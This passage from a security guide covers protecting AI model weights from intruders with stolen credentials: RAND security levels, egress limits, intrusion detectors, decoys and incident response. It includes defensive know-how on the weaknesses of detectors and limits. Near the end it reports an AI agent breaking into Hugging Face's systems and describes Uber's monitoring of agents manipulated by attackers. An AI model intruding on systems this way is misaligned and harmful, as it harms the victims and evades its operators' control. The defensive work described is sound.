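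Untracked copies of the weights are the main danger, because an intruder can take a forgotten copy from a test machine without any of the approvals required at the main store. RAND's second security level lets researchers make copies if the developer either blocks those that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At the third level, weights can be kept in only a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make more copies.

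The next step is to reduce the number of people with access. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. RAND also rules out access by any third-party service, which would include a coding agent from an outside vendor.

Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If each account again has a 0.5% chance of being hijacked in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 39% with 100 people who have access and about 10% with 20. Cutting the list is therefore worthwhile, but even a very short list leaves a risk that other controls must address.

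Losing direct access to the weights hinders some people's research more than others'. An engineer who only needs a model's test results loses little if someone else runs the test. A researcher who studies the model's internals may be unable to work at all unless the developer offers another way to do the same experiments.

### Temporary access and a second approver

A thief who hijacks an account with permanent permission to read the weights can use that permission at any hour. Suppose 50 people have permanent permission but each needs it for only four hours a week. If they got four-hour grants instead, an average of 1.2 of them would have access at any moment, and a thief who stole one person's session at a random time would have about a 2% chance of finding an active grant. An intruder can wait for the next grant while the stolen session token remains valid, so expiring grants work best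 when tokens also expire soon.

The system should also require a fresh touch of the security key. At SL2, RAND recommends this for every sensitive interaction, or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last touch. Like other repeated checks, this stops a thief with a copied token but not malware that is still on the laptop.

Multi-party authorisation requires a second person to approve access to the weights, so one hijacked account is less likely to expose them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's process, in which an employee signs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets the second party's approval at the time of the request. The permission then ends automatically.

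Approval protects the weights only if the approver checks each request carefully. An intruder who has read Ruth's chat knows what her team is working on and can write a convincing reason, and an approver who sees 30 requests a day may approve anything that looks normal. The approver should therefore contact the requester by phone or in person before granting access to a whole model. Having fewer requests also helps, which is another reason to give researchers ways to work without the file.

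An intruder who controls two employees' laptops can make a request on one and approve it on the other. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that guards the weights and putting it into use, so that other staff have time to notice a malicious change approved overnight. RAND also warns that two-person approval is worthless if an engineer can force a change through or edit the files directly.

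Approvals take little time. If 50 people each make two requests a week, and each request takes five minutes from the requester and five from the approver, approvals take about 17 hours a week, less than 1% of their working time. Waiting is a bigger problem. A researcher whose job fails on a Friday evening may lose the weekend if nobody is available to approve a look at the checkpoint. The developer can solve this by paying an approver extra to be on call. The 24-hour wait is more disruptive because it also delays urgent repairs, so the developer should apply it only to the small amount of code that guards the weights.

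### Narrow interfaces

Under the controls described so far, a person with a valid grant can still read the weights file. A narrow interface prevents this. It is a program that sits between people and the weights and carries out only certain operations. RAND describes three versions for SL3, and a developer can use different ones for different work.

In the strictest version, the security team approves a short list of functions. For customers, the interface accepts text and returns text. For researchers who fine-tune models, RAND suggests two functions. One takes inputs in numerical form, runs them through the model and returns the final layer's results. The other takes corrections to those results and returns the matching corrections to the inputs. Someone using a stolen account can call these functions but can't request the weights. The security team has to choose the functions carefully,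 because engineers who can define how the interface scores the model's output can easily use the scores to work out the weights.

Another version lets researchers run any code beside the weights but limits how much data can come out. This suits researchers trying new ideas, because they don't have to wait for the security team to approve each function. The limit must be low enough to hinder theft of the weights, and some experiments produce more data than it allows.

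For work that needs both free use of the weights and unlimited output, RAND suggests an isolated network in a guarded room, with no outside connections and no electronic devices carried in or out. A stolen account is useless there unless the thief also gets into the room. The arrangement is very inconvenient for researchers, who have to travel to the room, can't look things up on their own laptops while they work, and have to wait for a place if the room is full.

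RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows fail all three tests. Popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, which examines how a model produces its answers, needs full access to the weights. A developer that adopts narrow interfaces therefore has to rewrite these tools or move their users into the isolated room. Some of that research is meant to make models safer, so delaying it sets back safety work as well as reducing productivity.

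A developer could start by moving evaluation work off direct access to the weights, since most people doing it need only the model's answers. Interpretability tools could move later, once a version that runs where the weights are stored is ready. Until then, the accounts of people who still use the old tools most need short-lived access grants and a second approver.

### Egress limits

Egress limits, which restrict outbound data, rely on the fact that a large model's weights take up far more space than most of the data that legitimately leaves the machines holding them. Anthropic explains that security systems can detect unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic, and that a low enough limit would make it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed.

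The time it takes to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the speed at which they can leave the network. One terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second and 100 days under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. RAND's example for SL4 is a yearly limit of 5% of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for this model.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 gigabytes a day | At 50 gigabytes a year |
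|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 100 days | 20 years |
| Same model reduced to four bits per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 50 days | 10 years |
| A tenth of the original size | 100 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 10 days | 2 years |
| A small model with 8 billion parameters | 8 gigabytes | 6 seconds | Less than a day | 58 days |

The second and third rows matter because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that models still perform decently with four bits per parameter. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, the theft would take 10 days under the 10-gigabyte limit instead of 100.

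Even 100 days may not be enough time to catch an intruder, since the intruders in Mandiant's espionage cases typically went unnoticed for 122 days. The daily limit gives the security team time to spot the copying, but it only helps if someone is monitoring for it. Under the yearly limit, however, an intruder would have to stay hidden for years to take even a tenth of the model.

The limit must also apply to all accounts combined. If each of 50 researchers could take out 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controlled all their accounts could copy the model in two days. RAND's examples for SL3 include a total limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is under 10 gigabytes for this model, and an allowance of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. The two figures are compatible only for a model larger than 60 terabytes,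 so a developer with a smaller one should set the total first and then divide it among the accounts.

At SL3, software can enforce the limit, so an administrator's account may be able to turn it off. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce it, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. Even an intruder who controls every program on the machines can't send data faster than the cable allows.

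RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views may be right about different machines. A researcher who wants test scores and a few charts can probably manage with a gigabyte a month. A public service can't manage with 50 gigabytes a year. At four bytes per token (a piece of a word), that is 12.5 billion tokens a year, or about 400 per second. Giving 10,000 customers 50 tokens per second each would take 500,000 per second, more than 1,000 times the limit.

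The developer could give each group of servers its own limit on outgoing data, but an intruder who controlled several groups could copy a different part of the model from each. A public service therefore has to rely more on an interface that can return only answers. The tightest limits make most sense for checkpoint storage and research machines, which are also the systems an intruder is most likely to reach with a researcher's stolen account.

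#### What a limit can't protect

Small models can be stolen under almost any output limit that still lets people work. RAND cautions that limiting output may stop being a workable defence if much smaller models become dangerous. Adapters are smaller still, and a competitor may want one because it was trained on a company's private data. A developer should base each store's limit on the smallest thing in it worth stealing, and keep small valuable models behind an interface that can't return weights.

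Research ideas are even harder to contain. Under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example of a strict limit, a five-kilobyte note explaining a training technique could leave the network in 45 seconds. A limit on data transfer also can't stop someone from leaking an idea in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained one year's worth of techniques could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power.

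The main defence proposed for ideas is to divide knowledge among smaller groups and separate systems. This slows collaboration and is a much greater burden than restricting a few storage servers. Sealing the weights also protects some ideas, because a thief who gets a model's weights may work out some of the techniques behind them.

### Encryption during use

Ordinary encryption does little against a stolen account, because the storage system decrypts the weights for any account with the right permissions. The weights also have to be readable in memory while the model runs, so an intruder who controls the server can copy them from there.

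Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor sets aside a protected area that other software on the machine can't look into. In the arrangement RAND describes for SL4, it works as follows:

1. The protected area creates an encryption key that never leaves it.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with that key.
3. The area runs only code that the developer has audited and signed in advance.
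4. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answer.

An administrator of the server, or a thief with the administrator's account, can then stop or query the model but can't read its weights. This protection depends on the signed code, because including a function that returns the weights would make the encryption pointless.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. In 2024, however, RAND described the version for GPUs, the chips that run large models, as a young technology that might not be ready for everyday use. It also did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

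Confidential computing slows research mainly because code must be audited before it runs. A public service can run the same approved code for weeks, but a researcher may change an experiment ten times a day. If each change needed an hour of review, the reviews would take longer than the working day. Confidential computing therefore suits inference servers much better than exploratory research, which needs an output limit or an isolated room instead.

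### What RAND asks at each level

RAND's benchmarks combine these controls into five steps, each including the ones before it. RAND offers them as a guide, not a formal standard.

| Level | Where the weights may be | Who can reach them, and how | Limits on data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with standard cloud providers, encrypted where possible | Relevant groups of employees; the system logs access | None |
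| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | The full relevant development team, with security keys | None; regular searches for stray copies, or a block on making them |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing less secure | No direct reading outside an isolated network; 20 to 100 people, depending on the kind of access; nobody has permanent access | For researchers who run their own code, for example 1% of the size of the weights per year |
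| SL4 | Physically separate systems, with confidential computing where available | Only through special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary code | Enforced by hardware on all connections, for example 5% per year |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or purpose-built devices that can't output weights | Nobody works alone | From the isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month in total, after review by several people |

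The hypothetical role-restricted cluster has some features of SL3, such as temporary access grants and a second approver, but it falls short of that level because an approved person can still read the file over the network. The sealed system meets SL3's central requirement.

SL4 is stricter than SL3 in practice, even though its example limit is 5% instead of 1%, because it covers every connection, including the one that customers use. SL5's limit of 50 gigabytes a month is also stricter than it looks, because a program can't send the data automatically. Several people have to review anything that leaves, and the devices used to carry it may hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights.

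### What developers say they have done

Anthropic has published the most detailed description of its controls among the developers discussed here. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 new security controls, including the two-party approval described above and what it called preliminary egress limits. It also said partners who run its models must have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and approval of access to the models.

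Anthropic gave no figure for its egress limit, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. It expected to lower the limit over time and said that it might eventually have to move weights to isolated networks, and that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Its description does not specify whether an approved employee can read the raw file or only use it through a narrow interface. Under RAND's benchmark, letting employees read the raw file would be acceptable only on an isolated network.

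Anthropic designed the 2025 measures against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request it. Excluding these insiders is awkward for account security, because a thief using such a person's account looks much the same to the system as that person acting dishonestly. The measures were still meant to cover criminals with stolen accounts, and two-party approval should hinder both thieves and dishonest insiders.

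Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. The company's safety roadmap lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models as one of its main areas of work. Such a goal is weaker evidence than a description of a control already in use.

OpenAI's 2024 design also had multi-party approval and access grants that expire. The company later cut standing privileges, which should make a stolen account less useful, but a developer can do that without sealing the weights.

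On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. Faisal (2026) summarises the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3.

The rating comes from anonymous sources and covers every way of taking weights, including physical ones, so it doesn't measure how far an intruder could get with a stolen account. A company could fall just below level 3 because some researchers can still read raw weights, or because of a gap unrelated to accounts. But the rating is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 description of its security, which wasn't designed to stop states that target the company. It also suggests that neither developer has fully put in place the hardware-enforced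 limits and physically separate storage of level 4. Until they do, an intruder with a researcher's account and the skills to break the software around the weights may be able to get further than the account alone allows.

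## Spotting an intruder who signs in with valid credentials

Limits on access and outgoing data give defenders more time, but someone still has to notice the intruder. An intruder with a copy of Ruth's session token may not need malware, so antivirus software may find nothing. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who stayed in networks for over a year, often by relying on legitimate credentials and built-in tools instead of custom malware.

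Intruders move between machines with the same remote-management software that administrators use, so a rule that flags the software also flags routine maintenance (Larroche, 2026, *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*). Defenders can instead learn what each account normally does and look for departures from it.

### Signals of a stolen account

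| Signal | Records that show it | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in from a new device or location | Identity service | New laptop, conference trip |
| One session used from two places | Identity service and the services behind it | Switching a private network on or off |
| Reset followed by unusual access | Help desk and identity service | Catching up after losing a laptop |
| First-ever path between two machines | Servers' login records | On-call duty, new project |
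| Mass reading of repositories | Code repository | Coding agent at work |
| Access to weights outside a job | Weight storage and job scheduler | Backup or repair |

Most of these signals are useful only when a company compares records from different systems. The help desk's log shows that Ruth's account was reset, and the repository's log shows that the account opened 30 unfamiliar projects. Either event could be innocent, but the two within a day justify a call to her. If requests with the same session token come from London and Singapore an hour apart, Ruth can't have travelled between them, though a VPN may be disguising her location.

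A sign-in followed by no other activity can also be a sign of an intruder. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a set of computer-generated company records for testing detectors, includes suspicious sign-ins with no chat, email or project work afterwards. A real employee who signs in at midnight usually does something next. Because the records are artificial, they can't show how often this pattern occurs in real credential thefts.

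Mandiant also recommends watching for unusual bulk operations through APIs and odd use of connected apps' tokens. This monitoring matters for an AI developer because a thief may take research code or chat messages through an app without signing in as an employee.

### One intrusion among 36 million logins

Suppose a developer's systems record 100,000 logins a day, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. That makes 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. If one intrusion occurs that year and the detector flags it once, only one alert in 36,501 is real. At ten minutes per alert, analysts would spend nearly 17 hours a day on false alarms, and they would probably stop looking closely before the real one arrived.

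A detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of legitimate logins can therefore be almost useless. For one alert in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in four million logins.

Combining signals helps a lot. Suppose there are three signals, each of which appears in half of intrusions but only 0.1% of legitimate logins, and that they occur independently:

| Rule for raising an alert | False alerts a year | Chance of catching the intrusion |
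|---|---|---|
| One particular signal | 36,500 | 50% |
| Any of the three | About 109,000 | 88% |
| At least two of the three | About 109 | 50% |
| All three | Less than one | 13% |

Requiring at least two signals catches as many intrusions as relying on one, with less than 1/300 of the false alerts. The real gain would be smaller because legitimate users tend to trigger signals together. For example, a researcher who takes a new laptop to a conference sets off both the device and location signals. However, an intruder who stays for weeks gives the detector more than one chance to catch them.

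Companies can also use language models to sort alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. In one example, an alert flagged seven successful logins to one account from a single internal address. The system closed it as a false alarm because the login history was complete and contained no concrete evidence of an attack.

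That decision was sensible given those records, and a system like this could clear many of the 100 daily alerts. But a rule that requires concrete evidence of malice may miss stolen accounts, since each login can look normal on its own. Before closing an alert about someone with access to weights, the system should also check the help desk, repository and storage records.

In 2025, the median time between one group breaking in and a second group gaining access was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Mandiant therefore advises treating minor malware alerts as urgent, which adds to the pressure on analysts. A team that already gets 100 false alerts a day can't treat every alert as urgent, so Mandiant also recommends examining related events together instead of one by one.

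### How Hopper follows a chain of logins

Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, researchers at Dropbox and several universities, presented *Hopper*, a detector for lateral movement, at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They started from the observation that an intruder usually moves between machines to reach something the first victim couldn't open. The intruder will therefore at some point switch to another person's credentials and use them to enter a machine the first victim had no access to, a combination rarely seen among legitimate users.

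For example, an intruder on Ruth's laptop signs in to a shared analysis server as Ruth. There the intruder finds the credentials of Omar, an administrator, and uses them to sign in to the server that manages permissions. The logs contain one login by Ruth and one by Omar, and neither is remarkable. Hopper tries to work out that both came from Ruth's laptop:

1. It removes logins that don't let anyone run commands or read sensitive data, such as print jobs, along with routine automated logins that the security team has approved.
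2. It draws each remaining login as an arrow from one machine to another, labelled with the time and the account.
3. For each new login, it looks for logins into the starting machine during the previous 24 hours, the longest that a remote session at Dropbox could last. It then traces those logins back in the same way, which produces one or more possible paths.
4. It infers who started each path. If the path begins at a laptop, Hopper assumes that the laptop's owner is responsible. If it begins at a server, Hopper uses the account name in the first login.
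5. It checks whether the account changed along the way.

Hopper's next step depends on how certain the change is. If Omar hasn't signed in to the analysis server that day, the login under his name must have come from someone else's session. Hopper calls this a clear switch and raises an alert if the path reaches a machine that Ruth hasn't used in the past 30 days or so.

If Omar did sign in to the analysis server that morning, the second login could be his own. Hopper can't tell which path is the true one, so it first checks whether Ruth's supposed path reaches a machine that is new to her. If so, it measures three things over the past month:

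- on how many days the rarest login before the switch had occurred
- on how many days the rarest login from the switch onwards had occurred
- on how many days any path had connected the first machine to the last

For each measure, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that were more common than the one being scored, then multiplies the three shares. If the path is rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three measures, its score is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. When an old login has several possible paths, each counts as a fraction, so that busy servers don't distort the comparison.

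The security team decides how many of these uncertain alerts it can handle per day. If the limit is five, Hopper keeps a list of the 150 most suspicious uncertain paths from the past 30 days and raises an alert when a new path scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one on the list.

#### What it caught at Dropbox

The researchers had 15 months of Dropbox login records, from January 2019 to April 2020, covering 634 accounts, 2,327 machines and more than 784 million successful logins. Filtering left about 3.5 million logins. Hopper used the first two months as a history for comparison, and the researchers tested it on the other 13.

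The records contained no known real intrusion, so the test used one attack by Dropbox's professional red team (staff who imitate intruders) and 326 simulated attacks that started from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees. Some simulated attackers tried to spread as widely as possible, while others tried only to reach a particular valuable server.

Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, including the red team's. It raised 3,560 false alerts over 396 days, about nine a day. Of the 18 attacks it missed, nine involved wrong information about a machine or its owner. The other nine didn't score high enough to trigger an alert with a budget of five uncertain alerts a day, but Hopper would have caught them with a budget of 11.

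Filtering was much of the reason Hopper produced so few false alerts. In the test period, it reduced the logins to be checked from 1.8 million a day to about 7,400. Hopper raised false alerts on 0.12% of those, a slightly worse rate than that of the detector in the base-rate example. That is about nine false alerts a day, which take an hour and a half at ten minutes each. At the same rate, the unfiltered logins would have produced over 2,000 a day.

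Looking for a change of credentials also helped. Ho and colleagues compared Hopper with an earlier detector that looks for rare logins and discounts common patterns. To catch the same 309 attacks, the earlier detector raised 27,927 false alerts, nearly eight times as many as Hopper. Many rare logins were innocent, such as those by employees who were on call or back from a long holiday.

The detection rate deserves some caution because the same team designed both the detector and the simulated attacks. The red team's attack was a fairer test because the researchers didn't examine it until they had finalised Hopper. Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious path of that day, but it was only one attack.

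Hopper can also miss a thief who uses Ruth's account to read code that Ruth is allowed to read. The thief has no reason to switch credentials, so there may be no suspicious path to detect. The company needs other signals to catch this kind of theft, such as mass reading of repositories.

### What later studies dispute

Most later detectors use machine learning to predict which machines will connect, then flag connections that seem unlikely. Researchers often test them on login records that Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, released in 2015. The records cover 58 days on a real network of about 16,000 machines, during which a red team carried out an attack.

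Reported results have been impressive but hard to reproduce. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) re-ran five detectors and found that some published results held up much better than others. Settings such as the time span of each network snapshot had a significant effect. *CyberGFM* (2026), which adapts language model training methods to network records, reports higher precision than earlier detectors and further improvements in precision of up to 580% from extra training for the task.

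Larroche's July 2026 study criticizes how researchers have used the Los Alamos data. Several earlier tests kept only logins that used the same protocol as the red team, and one removed many users who weren't involved in the attack. A real security team couldn't filter the data this way, because it doesn't know in advance which protocol an intruder will choose or which users are uninvolved.

Larroche put the excluded logins back and tested three well-known detectors again. The full test contained about 370 million events, only 702 of them malicious. The measure was average precision, which is the share of flagged events that are real, averaged over stricter and looser settings:

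| Detector | Average precision reported earlier | Larroche's result |
|---|---|---|
| Argus | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| Euler | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Pikachu | Not reported | 0.00% |

About two in a million events are malicious, so Argus's precision of 0.09% is still several hundred times what random guessing would achieve. But it also means more than 1,000 false alarms for each real event, which no security team could handle. Argus scored over 98% on another common measure, which ignores how rare attacks are. A developer choosing a detector should therefore ask about the number of false alerts per day rather than an overall accuracy score.

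These figures may make the detectors look worse than they are in practice. As Larroche notes, the 702 events all belong to one simulated intrusion, and a team that spots a few of them can investigate and find the rest. Because the Los Alamos data contain only one intrusion, they are also a poor test of how many intrusions a detector would catch.

In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) tested the same kind of detector on four datasets. They also built a deliberately simple detector without a neural network, which ranked first on two of the four. When they allowed it to flag only 0.1% of harmless events, it found 34% of malicious events in the Los Alamos data and under 4% in each of the other three.

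They counted the red team's activity at Los Alamos as at least two dozen separate campaigns, while Larroche counted it as one intrusion. Their results for detecting campaigns there may therefore be a better measure of detecting repeated steps by the same attackers than of detecting different attackers.

Detection can also come too late. Zhao and Hassan replayed the data for 18 combinations of detector and dataset, and in every case the detector had to collect a batch of events before it could raise an alert, which caused a median delay of 40 minutes. A thief who can copy a one-terabyte model in 13 minutes could finish before the analysis began. Hopper can in principle check each login as it arrives.

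These three re-evaluations show that a detector's performance on one network is a poor guide to its performance on another. None of them tested Hopper, so they don't overturn its results. The Los Alamos data are also more than ten years old, and contain no coding agent activity and only one red team's methods. Before relying on any detector, a developer should test it on several months of logs from its own network, including a red team attack that the detector's designers haven't seen.

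### Decoy accounts and keys

A decoy reduces the base-rate problem because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The company creates an administrator account that nobody needs, or a fake key (a honeytoken), and places it where an intruder is likely to look. Any attempt to use it raises an alert.

Suppose a developer plants 1,000 decoys. Curious staff and automatic tools together set off one a week, and an intruder has a 50% chance of touching one. In a year with one intrusion, the developer would get 52 false alerts and an average of 0.5 real ones. About one alert in 105 would be real, compared with one in 36,501 for the login detector. Checking the false alerts would take less than nine hours, at ten minutes each.

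The chance that a thief uses a decoy key depends on how many real and decoy keys there are. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) considers a thief who can't tell them apart and picks one at random. If Ruth's files contain four real keys and four decoys, the chance of picking a decoy is 4 out of 8, or 50%. A thief who tries three different keys has a 93% chance of using at least one decoy. This assumes the decoys look real and the alert always works.

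Decoy keys have caught at least one real intruder. On April 26, 2025, someone exploited a flaw in an automated GitHub workflow at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, and copied some of its secrets. The intruder then tested which of the stolen keys worked. One was a decoy for Amazon's cloud service, and testing it set off an alert. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that the alert let the company contain the intrusion within minutes. The investigation found no changes to code and no access to production systems or customer data.

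Grafana had put a different decoy in each repository, and some that covered the whole organisation, so the alert also showed where the intruder had got in. An AI developer could do the same with its repositories, cluster settings and chat archives. It could also put a fake checkpoint in the weight storage, as long as backup programs and routine searches skip it.

Decoys cause some false alarms. Several Grafana Labs employees set them off while looking around, before the company had announced that it was using decoys. The company recommends caution with decoys in public repositories, where automatic scanners constantly find them. Telling staff about the decoys reduces accidental alerts but also warns dishonest insiders. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that decoys exist but tell only the security team where most of them are.

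Telling outsiders about decoys may also help. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that trials by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found some evidence that intruders become less confident when they know a company uses decoys, though about 90% of organisations preferred not to advertise theirs. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* describes the results as positive so far but warns of a false sense of security.

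A decoy reveals only an intruder who touches it. In May 2026, Grafana Labs detected the TanStack attack and replaced many of its own tokens, but the attackers got in with a real token it had missed. Decoys are cheap enough that an AI developer should use them widely, but a year without an alert doesn't mean nobody got in.

### How long intruders stay and who finds them

The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Mandiant attributes much of the increase to espionage cases and cases where North Korean IT workers had got jobs under false pretences. Each of these groups had a median of 122 days.

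Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. Attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases. Someone who steals a model to use in secret would stay quiet, so the espionage figure is probably a better guide for an AI developer than the overall median, though it also leaves out intrusions that nobody has found.

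Egress limits and detection make each other more useful. At 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder would need 10 days to copy a tenth of the one-terabyte model and 100 days to copy all of it. If the developer has a 5% chance each day of noticing the intruder, it has only a 40% chance of doing so within 10 days, but over 99% within 100 days. These figures assume that each day's chance is independent, which is unrealistic because whatever hides an intruder one day will often still work the next. The developer therefore shouldn't count on reaching 99%, and should add different kinds of detection instead of only waiting longer.

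### Why research clusters are hard to monitor

Hopper's published results come from Dropbox's corporate network, where logins were fairly predictable. Most employees connected directly from their laptops to the few servers they needed. Over 90% of machines received logins from at most 10 others and logged in to at most 10 others, which kept the number of possible paths small.

On many research clusters, people sign in to a shared entry machine and start work on others from there. If 200 researchers have used the entry machine in the past 24 hours, a login from it to another machine could belong to any of them. If they all continue through a second shared machine, there could be 200 × 200, or 40,000, possible combinations of logins. Ho and colleagues warn that this growth could exhaust the detection system's memory and cause many false alerts.

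Researchers' habits also change quickly. Ruth may use four machines in March and 400 in April because her experiment worked. She may also open new datasets for a new project or work at three in the morning to meet a deadline. A detector that treats these changes as suspicious will mostly flag legitimate research. Broad permissions make the problem worse, because an intruder who can already reach everything with Ruth's account doesn't need another person's credentials. Ho and colleagues advise organisations with such broad permissions to fix them first, since this would improve security more than any detector.

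On a cluster, rules that forbid specific actions may work better than predictions of normal behavior. For example, the service account that saves checkpoints should read them only while a training job is running. The developer can have each job attach its number to every request for weights, then compare the storage log with the job scheduler's list. A read without a matching job should raise an alert, however busy the cluster is. Backups and repairs need their own job numbers, and someone has to keep the rule up to date, but researchers can change their habits without triggering alerts.

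### Agents that act as their users

An employee who reads 40 projects in an hour looks suspicious, but a coding agent may do that as part of its routine work. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses an employee's credential, the logs don't show which of the two acted. A detector trained on such logs may treat mass reading as normal for that employee.

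The remedy is to give the agent a credential that names both Ruth and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the logs can then record who authorised an action and which agent carried it out. The detector can learn separate habits for each, so it would stand out again if Ruth herself read 40 projects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments, though others may be able to do so in some.

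An agent is harder to trace when it acts outside the company running it. When an agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face could see what it was doing there, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the test that had led to the intrusion. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the case to show that the victim's records may reveal the harmful actions without identifying the agent's operator.

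Separate identities also don't show whether Ruth or an intruder is instructing her agent. To find out, a company may want to see the instructions. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that Uber had used for over ten months. It collects what employees ask their agents, the agents' reasoning and the tools they use. One language model quickly screens each session, and another examines the suspicious ones using the tools' source code and company policies.

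In a test of 302 tasks, Uber's system detected 67% of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1% (at 95% confidence). The system handles over 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate could produce as many as 115 false alerts daily.

The system is designed mainly to catch agents that attackers have manipulated, for instance through a malicious tool. If Ruth asks for a summary and her agent reads her keys, the mismatch is suspicious. But if an intruder using her account asks for the keys, the request and the action match, so the system would have to recognise that the request itself breaks a rule. The system also collects most of its records only once an hour, too slowly to interrupt a quick theft, although it can block some credential leaks immediately.

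### The privacy cost to staff

Hopper needs fairly little personal information. Its records contain the time of each login, the account, the two machines and the owner of any laptop involved, but they can still show when someone works. At Dropbox, only authorised security employees could access the data, and the company's legal, privacy and security teams reviewed and approved the research.

Recording employees' prompts is much more intrusive. Ruth might ask her coding agent about a medical condition, a job elsewhere or a dispute with her manager. If she knows that the security team can read all her prompts, she may switch to a personal agent that the company can't monitor. The recorded prompts would also be valuable to an intruder, since they contain research ideas and sometimes keys. Monitoring does have benefits, though. Li and colleagues report that Uber's monitoring uncovered hundreds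 of credentials that employees had accidentally shared outside the company.

A developer can make monitoring less invasive for staff by starting with login and storage records and collecting prompts only from agents that can reach sensitive code or weights. Software can replace names with codes until an alert justifies revealing them, and the developer can require two people to approve revealing a name. The approval slows urgent investigations by a few minutes. The developer should also tell staff what it collects and forbid managers to use the records to judge how hard people work.

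Mandiant recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days, but the longer a company keeps prompts, the more it can learn about its staff. A company could keep login records for two years and delete prompts after 30 days unless they are part of an investigation. Storing the login records would cost little, since 100,000 logins a day at 500 bytes each take up about 18 gigabytes a year.

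## Shutting out an intruder and replacing every exposed credential

When an alert about Ruth's account turns out to be real, her employer may want to change her password first. That stops anyone from signing in with the old one, but it may not affect an intruder who is already inside.

### What a new password leaves working

| What the intruder has | Why it can outlast the password | What ends it |
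|---|---|---|
| Session token | The service checks the token, not the password | Ending sessions at the identity service and at each service behind it |
| Connected app | The app has its own refresh token | Withdrawing the app's authorisation |
| Access key | Programs present it without a password | Revoking the key |
| MFA device the intruder registered | The account treats it as Ruth's | Removing it, after checking with Ruth which devices are hers |
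| Second account the intruder created | It has its own password | Searching for accounts created since the theft |

Only some services end all sessions when a password changes, so a company has to find out in advance which ones do.

### The order of work

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs of the identity service, repositories and weight storage to a place the suspect account can't reach. Leave the laptop switched on, because a restart erases its memory.
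2. Isolate the device by cutting its network connection, then copy its memory and disk.
3. Suspend the account so that nobody can start a new session, then end the existing ones everywhere.
4. Remove connected apps, newly enrolled MFA devices and any accounts the intruder created. An intruder who still controls Ruth's coding agent could use it to read her new keys.
5. Rotate every key that the laptop or the account could read, even if nobody seems to have used it.
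6. Check what the intruder has done with each credential since the theft.
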